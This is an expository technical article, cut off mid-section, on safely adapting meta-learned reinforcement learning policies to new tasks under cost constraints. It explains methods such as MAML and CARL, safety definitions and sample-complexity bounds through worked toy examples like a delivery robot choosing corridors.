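# Safe adaptation of meta-learned policies to new tasks

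## What is a meta-learned policy, and what counts as safe on a new task?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) methods train an agent on many related decision problems so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Safe adaptation also requires the agent's behaviour to stay within limits, such as avoiding collisions and not exceeding a maximum speed or dose, while it is still finding out which problem it faces. The field takes its learning methods from meta-learning and most of its definitions of safety from constrained reinforcement learning.

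Reinforcement learning (RL) itself is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state $s$ of its environment and picks an action $a$; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r$. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, which sets the length of one episode. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects in an episode on average:

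$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The value of a single state is the same expectation, counted from that state onwards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. It starts without access to the transition probabilities or the rewards, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, including some that turn out badly.

### From many tasks to a new one

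In meta-RL, each task is an MDP drawn from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in reward, dynamics or starting states. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes the set-up as two nested loops. The inner loop is a learning procedure $f_\theta$ that turns the data $\mathcal{D}$ from one task into the parameters of a policy for that task, $\phi=f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ over many tasks so that the resulting policies earn more reward. Meta-training is the phase in which the outer loop runs, usually in a simulator. At deployment (or test time), the agent meets a new task and only the inner loop runs. Adaptation is the change in the agent's behaviour during deployment, and the meta-policy is the policy from which it starts.

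In a toy problem from the survey, an agent starts at the centre of a circle, and each task puts the goal at a different, unknown point on the rim. An ordinary RL algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to solve one such task from scratch. After meta-training on many goal positions, the agent can find a new goal within a few episodes. However, meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the learned procedure fits the training tasks and may do worse on others.

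One detail of the objective matters a good deal for safety. If a trial on a task lasts $H$ episodes and $G(\tau_k)$ is the discounted reward of episode $k$, the outer loop maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_k)\Big]$$

The number $K$ is the length, in episodes, of a free exploration period. The formula excludes the first $K$ episodes, so the agent can use them to do whatever yields the most information. If $K=0$, every episode counts. Beck and colleagues observe that a free period encourages risk-taking. This is harmless when a bad episode only wastes time, but when a bad episode can break something, the damage matters even if the formula excludes that episode.

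### How the agent adapts

The best-known form of adaptation is a few steps of gradient ascent from a learned starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced it under the name MAML. On a new task $i$ the agent runs the initial policy $\pi_\theta$ for a few episodes, estimates from them how the expected reward would change with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction of improvement:

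$$\phi_i=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta \hat J_i(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\hat J_i$ is the estimated value on task $i$ and $\alpha$ a step size. During meta-training the agent then runs the updated policy $\pi_{\phi_i}$ for a fresh batch of episodes, and the outer loop changes the starting point so that the result after the step improves:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i \hat J_i(\pi_{\phi_i})$$

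Computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner one, which involves second derivatives (or an approximation that drops them). The outer objective measures the performance of the adapted parameters $\phi_i$, not the initial parameters $\theta$, so it does not directly reward the initial policy for behaving well, even though that policy collects the first data in deployment. Each further adaptation step needs new episodes from the current policy, so every intermediate policy also runs on the real task.

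A different approach leaves the weights alone and treats the identity of the task as a hidden variable $z$. The agent keeps a belief $b_t(z)$, a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, and revises it after each observation. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, write the exact revision as Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{O_z(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}O_{z'}(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,b_t(z')}$$

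where $O_z$ is the probability of the new observation if $z$ is the true task. Suppose a wheeled robot thinks a wet floor and a dry floor equally likely, and a given manoeuvre makes its wheels slip with probability 0.8 on the wet floor and 0.2 on the dry one. After one slip its belief in the wet floor is 0.8, and after two it is about 0.94.

For tasks with many continuous parameters nobody can compute this update exactly, so a neural network, the encoder, approximates the belief from the data. Two influential methods use this approximation differently. PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues proposed in 2019, draws one guess $z$ from the belief at the start of an episode, acts as if it were true for the whole episode, and then updates the belief. VariBAD, from Zintgraf and colleagues, trains the encoder to predict the next states and rewards, and passes the mean and variance of the belief to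 the policy at every step so that the agent can take its uncertainty into account. Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot looking for a stove along a curved kitchen counter. A robot that samples guesses walks to one unchecked spot per episode, while a robot that plans with its uncertainty walks along the counter until it reaches the stove. The difference matters more for safety than this example suggests, because an agent that treats one guess as certain has no reason to be careful about the other tasks it might be facing.

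The remaining approach drops the explicit belief and lets a network with fixed weights read the history. In RL² ("fast RL via slow RL"), which Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues developed separately around 2016, the network is recurrent and carries a hidden state from step to step:

$$h_t=f_\theta(s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},h_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,h_t)$$

The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next, so what the agent experienced in the first episode can affect what it does in the fifth. Ordinary RL trains the weights to maximise reward over the whole trial, with $K=0$.

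Algorithm distillation (Laskin and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result by imitation. The method, as described in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), is to run existing RL algorithms on many tasks, record their complete learning histories, and train a network to predict the next action from the state and the history $H_t$ so far, with the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,H_t)$. Later episodes in a recorded history tend to be better than early ones, so the network learns to reproduce the improvement and not just one finished policy. It will presumably also reproduce the poor early episodes, including their violations, unless something in the training prevents it. The history is called the context, and adaptation through the context alone is called in-context adaptation. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026)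 traces the field's landmark algorithms up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer that adapts this way.

None of these mechanisms is best everywhere, because those that adapt fastest after a first mistake are also the least able to learn unfamiliar tasks. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that must learn which objects in a kitchen are hot. An agent using a gradient method may touch the stove several times before it has enough data for one useful update, and a noisy update can make the policy worse. A history-conditioned network can change its behaviour after a single touch, but it will probably fail to learn about an appliance that no training kitchen contained. A gradient method still can, given enough data. Methods that infer a latent task share the network's weakness when their learned representation cannot represent the new task.

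### Cost, budget and margin

Reward alone is an awkward way to express a limit, since a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $d$. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

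A policy is feasible on a task if it meets the constraint there, but papers write the constraint differently. Moeini and colleagues sum the undiscounted cost over an episode and let the user set the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use an infinite horizon and reverse the sign, so a policy is feasible if its constraint value $V_c$ is at least zero. A cost budget $d$ can be written in this form too. With an infinite horizon, adding $(1-\gamma)d$ at every step and subtracting the cost gives $V_c=d-J_c$, which is non-negative exactly when the discounted cost $J_c$ is within the budget.

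Many results require more than feasibility. A policy is $\xi$-feasible if its expected cost is below the budget by a safety margin of at least $\xi$, or $J_c(\pi)\le d-\xi$. Slater's condition for a single task requires that some policy has a strictly positive margin. If the budget is 10 and the most cautious policy has an expected cost of 7, the condition holds with $\xi=3$. If the most cautious policy costs exactly 10, the task is solvable but the condition fails. For finite action sets, Ni and Kamgarpour use the condition to guarantee that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The margin also matters in practice because a learner estimates costs from noisy samples and changes its policy in steps. With a margin of 3, an estimate can be wrong, or a step can raise the cost, by up to 3 before the policy violates the constraint. Assuming that one policy has a margin on every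 task is stronger than assuming Slater's condition for each task separately.

### Free violations in training, costly ones in deployment

Almost all work on the subject assumes that the agent can do more in training than in deployment, and Ni and Kamgarpour state this assumption explicitly. In training, the agent has a simulator, may violate constraints any number of times, and can query the outcome of any action in any state. In deployment, it can only run a policy from the initial state and observe the result, and it may not violate the constraints. They mention training for a robot hand, where engineers draw surface friction and joint damping at random from bounded intervals, so that each draw gives a new task.

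Suppose a mobile robot has to reach a goal in a building without hitting anything. A new building has different goals and obstacles, so both the reward function and the cost function change. In a simulator, the agent can learn where collisions come from by having a thousand of them, which uses little computing time, but a single collision in a hospital corridor may injure somebody.

For medicine, insulin dosing makes a good illustration. Patients differ in how strongly a unit of insulin lowers their blood glucose, so each patient is a task. The state contains recent readings and meals, the action is a dose, the reward is time in the healthy range, and the cost is 1 for every reading that is dangerously low. An agent can overdose simulated patients freely during meta-training. With a real patient it does not know the sensitivity to insulin at first, it can only learn it by giving doses, and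 the first dose already counts. (The case is hypothetical. Ni and Kamgarpour name healthcare as an application, but they test their method in a gridworld, a small simulated board of squares.)

### What the word "safe" leaves open

Two methods can both be called safe yet give the insulin patient quite different guarantees, partly because the limit can apply either to expected cost per episode or to every state. Expected cost is an average, so with a budget of 1, a policy that causes no low readings in 99 episodes and 100 in the next is feasible. Li and colleagues consider this formulation often ill-suited to real applications and instead use a state-wise constraint, which requires the agent to avoid unsafe states at every step with high probability.

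The objection holds for loose budgets but is weaker for tight ones. If cost is the undiscounted number of unsafe steps in an episode, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected cost. A budget of 0.01 therefore means that, on average, at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. With a budget of zero, the expected-cost and state-wise constraints are equivalent, up to events of probability zero. But no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails, and methods that rely on a margin below the budget no longer have one. An expected-cost limit seems natural for harms that add up, like wear on a joint. For harms where one occurrence is too many, either the budget has to be very small or the constraint has to be state-wise.

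Safety guarantees also differ in which policies they cover. Some cover only the final adapted policy. Ni and Kamgarpour place the method of Cho and Sun (2024) in this group because its adapted policy satisfies the new task's constraints, but the method does not address safe exploration. They define safe exploration as requiring every policy $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that is run on the new task during adaptation to be feasible. Others call this anytime safety. Moeini and colleagues explain that the distinction rarely came up before because an ordinary RL agent is deployed on a task it has already learned, so only its final policy is run in deployment, whereas an adapting agent learns during deployment. For a network with fixed weights, the same requirement applies to each episode, because the network's behaviour changes as the context grows. Harm can still accumulate under safe exploration. Fifty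 adaptation episodes with an expected cost of 2 each are all feasible under a per-episode budget of 2, but their total expected cost is 100.

A meta-policy can meet its constraint on average over the task distribution or on each task separately, and Ni and Kamgarpour find both versions in earlier work. Suppose each patient is a task and the budget is 5. If nine patients in ten have an expected cost of 2 and the tenth has an expected cost of 20, the average is 3.8, so the constraint holds on average. It would still hold if the tenth patient's expected cost rose to 32. An average constraint is reasonable for an operator responsible for a whole fleet of robots, but it doesn't protect a person whose task is unusual.

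These choices are independent, so a method can be strict on one and lenient on another. Li and colleagues require safety at every state from the first step on, but they take the probability of staying safe over both the draw of the task and what happens within it. A policy with a 95 per cent chance of staying safe could therefore be certain to fail on one task in twenty. Ni and Kamgarpour limit only the expected cost, so a feasible policy may pass through bad states, but they require every policy the agent runs to be feasible on the particular task it has met (with high probability, since the agent learns from samples). Neither definition implies the other, and readers can infer little about safety under one from a low violation rate under the other unless they know how the violations are spread over states, episodes and tasks.

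## Why is it hard to learn a new task fast without breaking constraints?

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A delivery robot crosses a building once per episode. It can take the left or right corridor for a reward of 10, or a long detour for a reward of 2. The detour always has a cost of 0, but which corridor is dangerous depends on the task. In task A, which has a probability of 0.95, the left corridor has a cost of 0 and the right one has a cost of 10. In task B, these costs are reversed. The cost budget is 1 per episode. The rewards are the same in both tasks and taking the detour gives no information about the task, so the robot can only find out which task it faces by entering a corridor.

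If the robot always goes left, its expected cost averaged over the tasks is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half the budget. In task B, however, it incurs a cost of 10 in every episode. An adaptive robot would switch corridors after the first bad episode, but by then it would already have run a policy with ten times the permitted cost.

To stay within the budget on both tasks from the start, the robot can choose at random, going left with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise taking the detour. Its expected cost in task B is $10\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.1. The left corridor is harmless in task A, but the robot doesn't know which task it is in, so the same limit applies. At $\alpha=0.1$, it takes $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=9$ detours on average before its first trip through the corridor. Each detour earns 8 less than the corridor would have, so the robot loses an average of 72 reward before it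 learns anything.

The agent can shorten the wait by also going right with probability 0.1, because its expected cost is then exactly 1 in either task. It enters a corridor in one episode out of five, so it takes 4 detours on average and loses only 32. But in task A, its first trip goes through the dangerous corridor half the time, which raises the expected total cost of learning which task it is in from 0 to 5. Both policies are feasible on both tasks, but the faster one uses more of the budget.

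If no costly step is ever allowed, $\alpha$ must be 0. The robot then takes the detour in every episode and loses 8 each time, even though it assigns a 95 per cent probability to the left corridor being safe and a single trip would show whether it is.

The example makes the problem harder than it may be in practice, because a real robot might hear machinery or see a warning sign on its way. These cues would let it learn about the constraints with less risk of breaking them. Fast learning and constraint satisfaction conflict to the extent that the agent can learn about constraints only by taking actions that may violate them.

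### How an adapting agent comes to break its constraints

Exploration is risky, and the usual training objective favours it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this objective as allowing a policy to sacrifice performance in early attempts if what it learns raises the total return later. Suppose the delivery robot maximises reward minus cost over a hundred episodes. Going left in the first episode has a 0.05 probability of incurring a cost of 10, an expected loss of 0.5, while a single detour loses 8. The robot therefore goes left at once, which is the right decision for that objective but breaks the budget in task B.

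A larger penalty on early mistakes may make the agent explore too little. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) examines agents that maximise cumulative reward on problems where exploring lowers reward at first. Exploring raises total reward only if the agent then exploits what it has found fairly consistently, which it cannot yet do early in meta-training. Exploring therefore has a negative expected value at that stage, so training removes it, and the agent never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit. In the paper's example, a choice among slot-machine arms, the agent settles on a first arm that is better than average but not the best. A safety penalty would probably make the problem worse by further reducing the return from early exploration, though *First-Explore* deals only with reward.

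As the insulin patients showed earlier, a constraint averaged over tasks can hide rare bad ones. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure safety over $T$ tasks by the task-averaged constraint violation

$$\bar R_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[J_{c,t}(\hat\pi_t)]-d_t\big)$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that the learner returns for task $t$ and $d_t$ is that task's budget. The terms of the sum can be negative, so unused budget on one task offsets an excess on another. The robot that always goes left is 1 below the budget in task A and 9 above it in task B, which gives a long-run average of −0.5. If the formula counted only the excesses, the result would be 0.45, and the violation would be visible. (Khattar and colleagues prove bounds on $\bar R_c$, which a later section covers.)

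Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, also use a mean over training tasks for the constraint in their outer loop. They recognise that the gradients of different tasks point in different directions and that following their average can take the meta-policy out of the safe region. They correct for this by projecting the step back onto the constraint set. However, the outer constraint is still a mean estimated from a batch of training tasks, and a batch of ten has a 60 per cent chance of not including task B.

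A gradient step can also leave the feasible set even when the agent starts inside it. Cho and Sun use constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, for each update. CPO replaces the true cost with a straight-line approximation around the current weights $\theta_k$. It then looks for the best step that satisfies

$$J_c(\theta_k)-d+a^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0$$

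within a trust region, a small neighbourhood in which the approximation should be good. Here $a$ is the estimated gradient of the cost.

The delivery robot shows how the approximation can fail. Suppose its policy has one weight $w$ and it goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. This probability starts at 0.05, so the robot's expected cost in task B is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the budget. The slope of the cost at that point is 0.475, so the straight-line approximation predicts that the robot can raise $w$ by about 1.05 before it reaches the budget. But the true cost curve bends upwards, so that step raises the expected cost to 1.31, above the budget of 1. The gradient in this calculation is exact, so the whole error comes from the shape of the curve. A smaller trust region would reduce the error, but the robot would learn more slowly.

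In practice the gradient isn't exact either. Finn and colleagues estimate it from a small number of episodes, because fast adaptation means learning from little data. If the robot runs 20 episodes with a 5 per cent chance of going left in each, there is a 36 per cent chance that it never enters the corridor. Its measured cost is then zero, and it appears to have twice as much budget to spare as it really has. When no step in the trust region satisfies the approximate constraint, CPO falls back on steps that reduce the cost regardless of reward, which helps an agent recover from a violation it has already committed.

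*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts without changing the network's weights, but its method has a similar delay. The agent becomes more cautious as a penalty weight rises, but this weight starts at zero in every deployment and rises only after an episode exceeds the budget. Each update estimates the expected cost from a single episode. If a robot goes left one time in ten in task B, nine episodes in ten have zero cost, and the weight falls or stays at zero after each of them.

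Even methods designed for safety can violate constraints by a large margin in tests. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a comparison method called Safe Meta often far exceeded its budget on simulated tasks, for example with an average episode cost of about 6 against a budget of 1. Safe Meta is probably the method from Xu and Zhu's *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Moeini and colleagues also use as a baseline under nearly the same name. Xu and Zhu prove that each adapted policy is safe if the policy before it is safe and a parameter of the update has a suitable value. If Safe Meta is their method, the violations probably occurred because the tests did not meet those conditions.

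An agent may also infer the wrong task and act on that inference too confidently. Li and colleagues point out that the same physical state can be safe under one belief about the task and unsafe under another. Suppose the delivery robot can listen at the door of the left corridor, where it hears a noise with probability 0.8 in task B but only 0.1 in task A. If it hears the noise, the probability of task B rises from 0.05 to about 0.30 by Bayes' rule. Task A is still more likely, so a robot that commits to its best guess goes left, with an expected cost of about 3. A robot that samples a task from its belief, as PEARL does, has a higher expected cost of about 4.2, because it sometimes goes right, usually when that is the dangerous choice. A robot that compared these expected costs with its budget would take the detour.

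### An early attempt at cautious adaptation

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) provided early experimental evidence on this problem in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. They compare cautious adaptation to driving an unfamiliar rental car, where the driver goes slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds. Their agent first trains in varied simulated environments where accidents do no harm. It then moves to a target environment, usually outside the range of the training ones, where a catastrophe ends the episode.

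Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks that each predict the next state. The environments differ and the networks do not know which one they are in, so the spread of their predictions reflects the range of things that might happen somewhere new. To choose an action, CARL generates many candidate action sequences, simulates each one with the ensemble, and executes the first action of the best. One version scores a sequence by its worst predicted outcomes (in the experiments, the worst half). The other version also predicts which states are catastrophic and uses the score

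$$R_\lambda(u)=R(u)-\lambda\, g(u)$$

where $u$ is the action sequence, $R(u)$ its average predicted reward, $g(u)$ the predicted probability of catastrophe summed over the steps, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. After each action CARL records the outcome and retrains the ensemble on the new data together with the old, which gradually narrows the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four simulated problems:

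- balancing a pole on a cart, with poles up to 2.5 units long after training on lengths between 0.4 and 0.8
- driving a car round a corner, with cars up to twice as wide as any in training
- running with a two-legged simulated robot, the half-cheetah, after one of its joints has failed
- rotating two balls in a robot hand, with balls larger than those in training

MAML, the gradient-based approach, did badly. It received 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL so that it would train stably, but on the pole task it still reached a catastrophic state in nearly every episode, even with a pole from the training range. The CARL paper suggests that MAML may need many more adaptation episodes than the ten allowed. On the driving and ball tasks, MAML did not train stably.

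This comparison does not isolate the effect of caution, because CARL has a predictive model of the environment and MAML does not. A better control is the same model-based agent, retrained on new data but planning only for reward. With the widest car, that agent hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode, while CARL with the catastrophe penalty collided far less often and was the only method to complete the turn. When Zhang and colleagues added the penalty without changing the network weights, the car drove more slowly and turned more widely, so the gain on this task came from the planning and not from a better model.

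Caution sometimes reduced reward and did not always prevent failure. Within the training range, on the pole and driving tasks, CARL with the catastrophe penalty earned slightly less reward than its competitors. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly all methods failed in every episode, though CARL kept the pole up for longer before it fell. On the half-cheetah, considering only low rewards was apparently not enough to keep the robot's head off the floor. That version of CARL earned about 750, against about 1,400 for the version with explicit catastrophe labels and nearly 1,200 for the agent with no caution.

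CARL also has no guarantee, and its penalty does not set a limit on risk. If we treat the dangerous corridor as one catastrophic state, the left corridor initially scores $10-0.05\lambda$ and the detour scores 2. A robot with $\lambda$ below 160 therefore goes left immediately, and one with $\lambda$ above 160 never does, because nothing it meets on the detour will change its estimate of the risk. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, and no value makes the robot try the left corridor cautiously.

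The year after CARL, *MESA* (2021) meta-learned the estimate of risk itself. It uses recorded data from several environments to train a safety critic, a function that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a violation. It then adjusts the critic to a new environment with a small dataset that someone must first collect there. Later methods by Khattar, Cho, Xu, Ni and their co-authors replaced the penalty with an explicit budget, which made it possible to ask what can be proved about an agent's safety as it adapts.

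### Why a proof takes so many episodes

The agent cannot observe the expected cost of a policy directly. It has to run the policy for some episodes and average the costs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading that average can be. If the cost of an episode always lies in an interval of width $R$, and $\bar C_n$ is the mean cost of $n$ independent episodes, then

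$$\Pr\big(\bar C_n\le J_c(\pi)-t\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\Big)$$

for any $t>0$. Suppose that episode costs lie between 0 and 25 and that the measured mean is 1 below the budget. If the policy were in fact infeasible, its true expected cost would exceed the budget, so the measurement would be more than 1 too low. To reduce the probability of such an error to 5 per cent, set $t=1$ and solve for the number of episodes:

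$$n=\frac{25^2\,\ln 20}{2}\approx 937$$

If the policy doses insulin and an episode lasts a day, that is more than two and a half years.

The number of episodes required depends mostly on the margin by which the measured mean cost falls below the budget and on the range of possible episode costs. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number only from 937 to 1,440, but halving the margin from 1 to 0.5 increases it to 3,745. Ten episodes, the number that Zhang and colleagues allowed on three of their tasks, would prove feasibility only for a policy whose measured mean was about 9.7 below the budget. Stopping every episode as soon as its cost reached 5 would reduce the requirement from 937 episodes to 38.

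Adaptation requires even more episodes because the policy keeps changing. If the agent makes 20 updates, achieving 95 per cent confidence in all of the resulting policies together takes about 1,870 episodes for each, or more than 37,000 in total, unless the agent can reuse old data.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the costs. The best case for such a test is that the agent has seen no cost. Suppose the budget is 1 and no episode costs more than 25. An infeasible policy would then incur some cost in more than 4 per cent of its episodes, so the probability of 74 episodes in a row without any cost would be below 5 per cent. Those 74 episodes would be enough, but they are still far more than the handful in which a meta-learned agent is supposed to adapt.

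The larger problem is that every one of these episodes must itself be safe. The agent would have to run the new policy hundreds of times to show that it is feasible, but under safe exploration it may run the policy only if it is feasible. It can get round this by mixing. In each episode it runs the new policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and a policy already known to be safe otherwise. The mixture stays within the budget, whatever the new policy does, if

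$$\alpha\le\frac{m}{m+x}$$

where $m$ is the margin of the safe policy and $x$ is the largest amount by which the new one could exceed the budget. For the delivery robot the detour has a margin of 1 and the corridor could exceed the budget by 9, which gives 0.1 again. Ni and Kamgarpour begin their adaptation on a new task with a weight of this form. They use a more cautious value for the worst case and subtract a little from the margin to allow for errors from training. Mixing also slows learning down. If the cost of the corridor varied so much that the robot needed 937 trips to judge it, and $\alpha$ stayed at 0.1, it would need more than 9,000 episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour raise the weight as evidence comes in, and they prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs.

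### What the agent has to know in advance

The mixing argument assumes that the agent already has a safe policy. Without one, it may be impossible to start safely. If the detour is removed, the delivery robot must go left with some probability $p$ and right otherwise. Its expected cost is $10(1-p)$ in task A and $10p$ in task B. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is over the limit of 1. A robot that knew which task it faced could take the corridor that costs nothing, leaving a margin of 1, so Slater's condition holds for each task separately. But no policy for the first episode satisfies the constraint in both tasks.

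An agent has to choose its first policy before it has any data from the new task, whatever learning method it uses. For that first policy to be safe, the agent in practice needs either a policy that is safe on every task or a model accurate enough to identify a safe one for the new task.

A simultaneously feasible policy meets the constraint on every task in the family. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that such a policy exists with a common margin $\xi>0$, and call this the simultaneous Slater's condition. They need the assumption because the optimal policy for one task may violate the constraints of another. They note that the assumption holds in autonomous driving if some policy avoids all collisions in every task. Xu and Zhu also start from a policy that is feasible on every task. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Xu and Zhu's procedure finds this policy in simulation by repeatedly improving it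 on the training task whose constraint it currently violates most.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application. Many robots can stop, and standing still is often a safe policy for all tasks, although stopping on a motorway is dangerous. In the insulin example, if the cost counts only dangerously low readings, a very small dose is safe for everybody. If it also counts dangerously high readings, a dose that is too large for a sensitive patient may be too small for a resistant one, so there may be no single dosing policy that is safe for both.

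The size of the common margin determines how quickly the agent can learn. Suppose the detour has a cost of 0.5 instead of 0. The robot's margin halves to 0.5, and the largest allowed $\alpha$ is 0.5/(0.5 + 9), or 1/19. In task A, the robot now takes 18 detours on average before its first trip through the corridor and loses 144 reward, twice as much as before.

A model with bounded error can replace a universally safe policy. If the robot's map puts the cost of the left corridor at 0, and the map is known never to be wrong by more than 1, the robot can go left in the first episode. But this requires a known limit on the error, which a record of good predictions does not provide. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier model-based safety methods generally relied on strict assumptions, such as linear dynamics or quadratic costs. Their own ensemble avoids such assumptions but gives no bound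 on its prediction error.

Ni and Kamgarpour in fact need both kinds of knowledge. Their common safe policy comes from a finite set of training tasks, so they have to show that it remains safe on a real task that is not in the set. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference in rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities, and require the real task to lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some training task, where

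$$(8L+18)\,\varepsilon\le\xi,\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 190. A safety margin of 1, on a scale where the constraint value can be at most 10, then requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.00065, so no transition probability in the real world could differ from the simulator's by more than about 0.065 percentage points. Few simulators of physical systems are likely to be that accurate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may well be safe under larger errors, but the theorem does not cover them. A later section discusses what happens when the real task is unlike the training tasks.

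### Four guarantees in order of strength

An agent with less prior knowledge has to accept a weaker guarantee or learn more slowly. All rows of the table use the same budget, every constraint below the first row applies to each task separately, and none of the guarantees allows for failure, so each row implies the one above it. The last two columns give the consequences for the delivery robot in a long deployment.

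| What stays within the limit | What the robot can do | Reward lost in task A | Cost in task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, averaged over tasks | Always go left | 0 | 10 in every episode |
| Expected cost of the final policy | Go left once, then use the safe corridor | 0 | 10, in the first episode |
| Expected cost of every policy it runs | Go left with probability 0.1 until the first trip, then use the safe corridor | 72 on average | 10, after 9 detours on average |
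| Every state it visits | Always take the detour | 8 in every episode | 0 |

Khattar and colleagues bound the average over tasks. Cho and Sun constrain a mean during meta-training, but their guarantee on a new task covers the final policy. Xu and Zhu, Ni and Kamgarpour, and Moeini and colleagues aim for safety in every policy the agent runs, while Li and colleagues constrain every state.

For most applications, the most important practical difference is probably whether the constraint applies to every policy or only the final one, because only the former covers the period when the agent knows least. But in task B the robot incurs a total cost of 10 under either guarantee. Constraining every policy only makes the bad trip likely to come later. If the deployment lasts five episodes, the probability of a bad trip falls from 1 to 0.41, but if it lasts a hundred, the trip is practically certain.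 For wear on a joint, this may not matter. If the cost of 10 represents an injury, the delay helps little unless the robot can use the extra time to learn about the corridor in some other way.

The order in the table also no longer holds if a guarantee allows some probability of failure over randomly drawn tasks, as Li and colleagues' guarantee does. If the required probability of staying safe is 95 per cent, the robot can always go left, as in the first row.

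## What is guaranteed when constraints are built into the learned starting point?

The most direct way to add a cost budget to meta-learning is to keep the structure of MAML but make its learning step constrained by the budget. The agent still learns a starting policy from many tasks and improves it on each new one. Khattar and colleagues use a constrained solver within an online-learning problem and prove bounds on averages over a long series of tasks. Cho and Sun differentiate through the constrained update. In both methods, the budget applies to the adapted policy, and the starting policy may exceed it.

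### Learning where to start from a series of tasks

In Khattar and colleagues' setting, tasks arrive one after another, and the agent knows when each new task begins. Within each task, a CMDP solver makes $M$ policy updates. An online learner chooses the solver's starting policy $\phi_t$ and learning rate $\alpha_t$ before each task and corrects these choices afterwards. They call this the CMDP-within-online framework.

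The solver is CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021. At each update, CRPO estimates the current policy's reward and cost. If the estimated cost is at most $d_t+\eta_t$, where $d_t$ is the budget and $\eta_t$ a small tolerance, CRPO changes the policy to raise the reward. Otherwise it changes the policy to lower the cost, regardless of reward. It returns a policy $\hat\pi_t$ drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. The policies that failed the check also ran on the task, and the analysis allows the check to fail in half or more of the $M$ updates.

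One formula limits both the reward that $\hat\pi_t$ loses against the best feasible policy $\pi_t^*$ and the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the solver's value estimates are exact, neither quantity is larger than

$$\frac{2}{\alpha_t M}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\phi_t)\big]+\frac{4\alpha_t|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

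Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\nu_t^*$ is how often the best policy visits each state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the starting policy is from the best one. At a single state it is $\sum_a \pi_t^*(a\mid s)\ln\big(\pi_t^*(a\mid s)/\phi_t(a\mid s)\big)$, which is zero if the two policies agree. If there are four actions, and the best policy always takes the same one while the starting policy picks uniformly at random, the divergence is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

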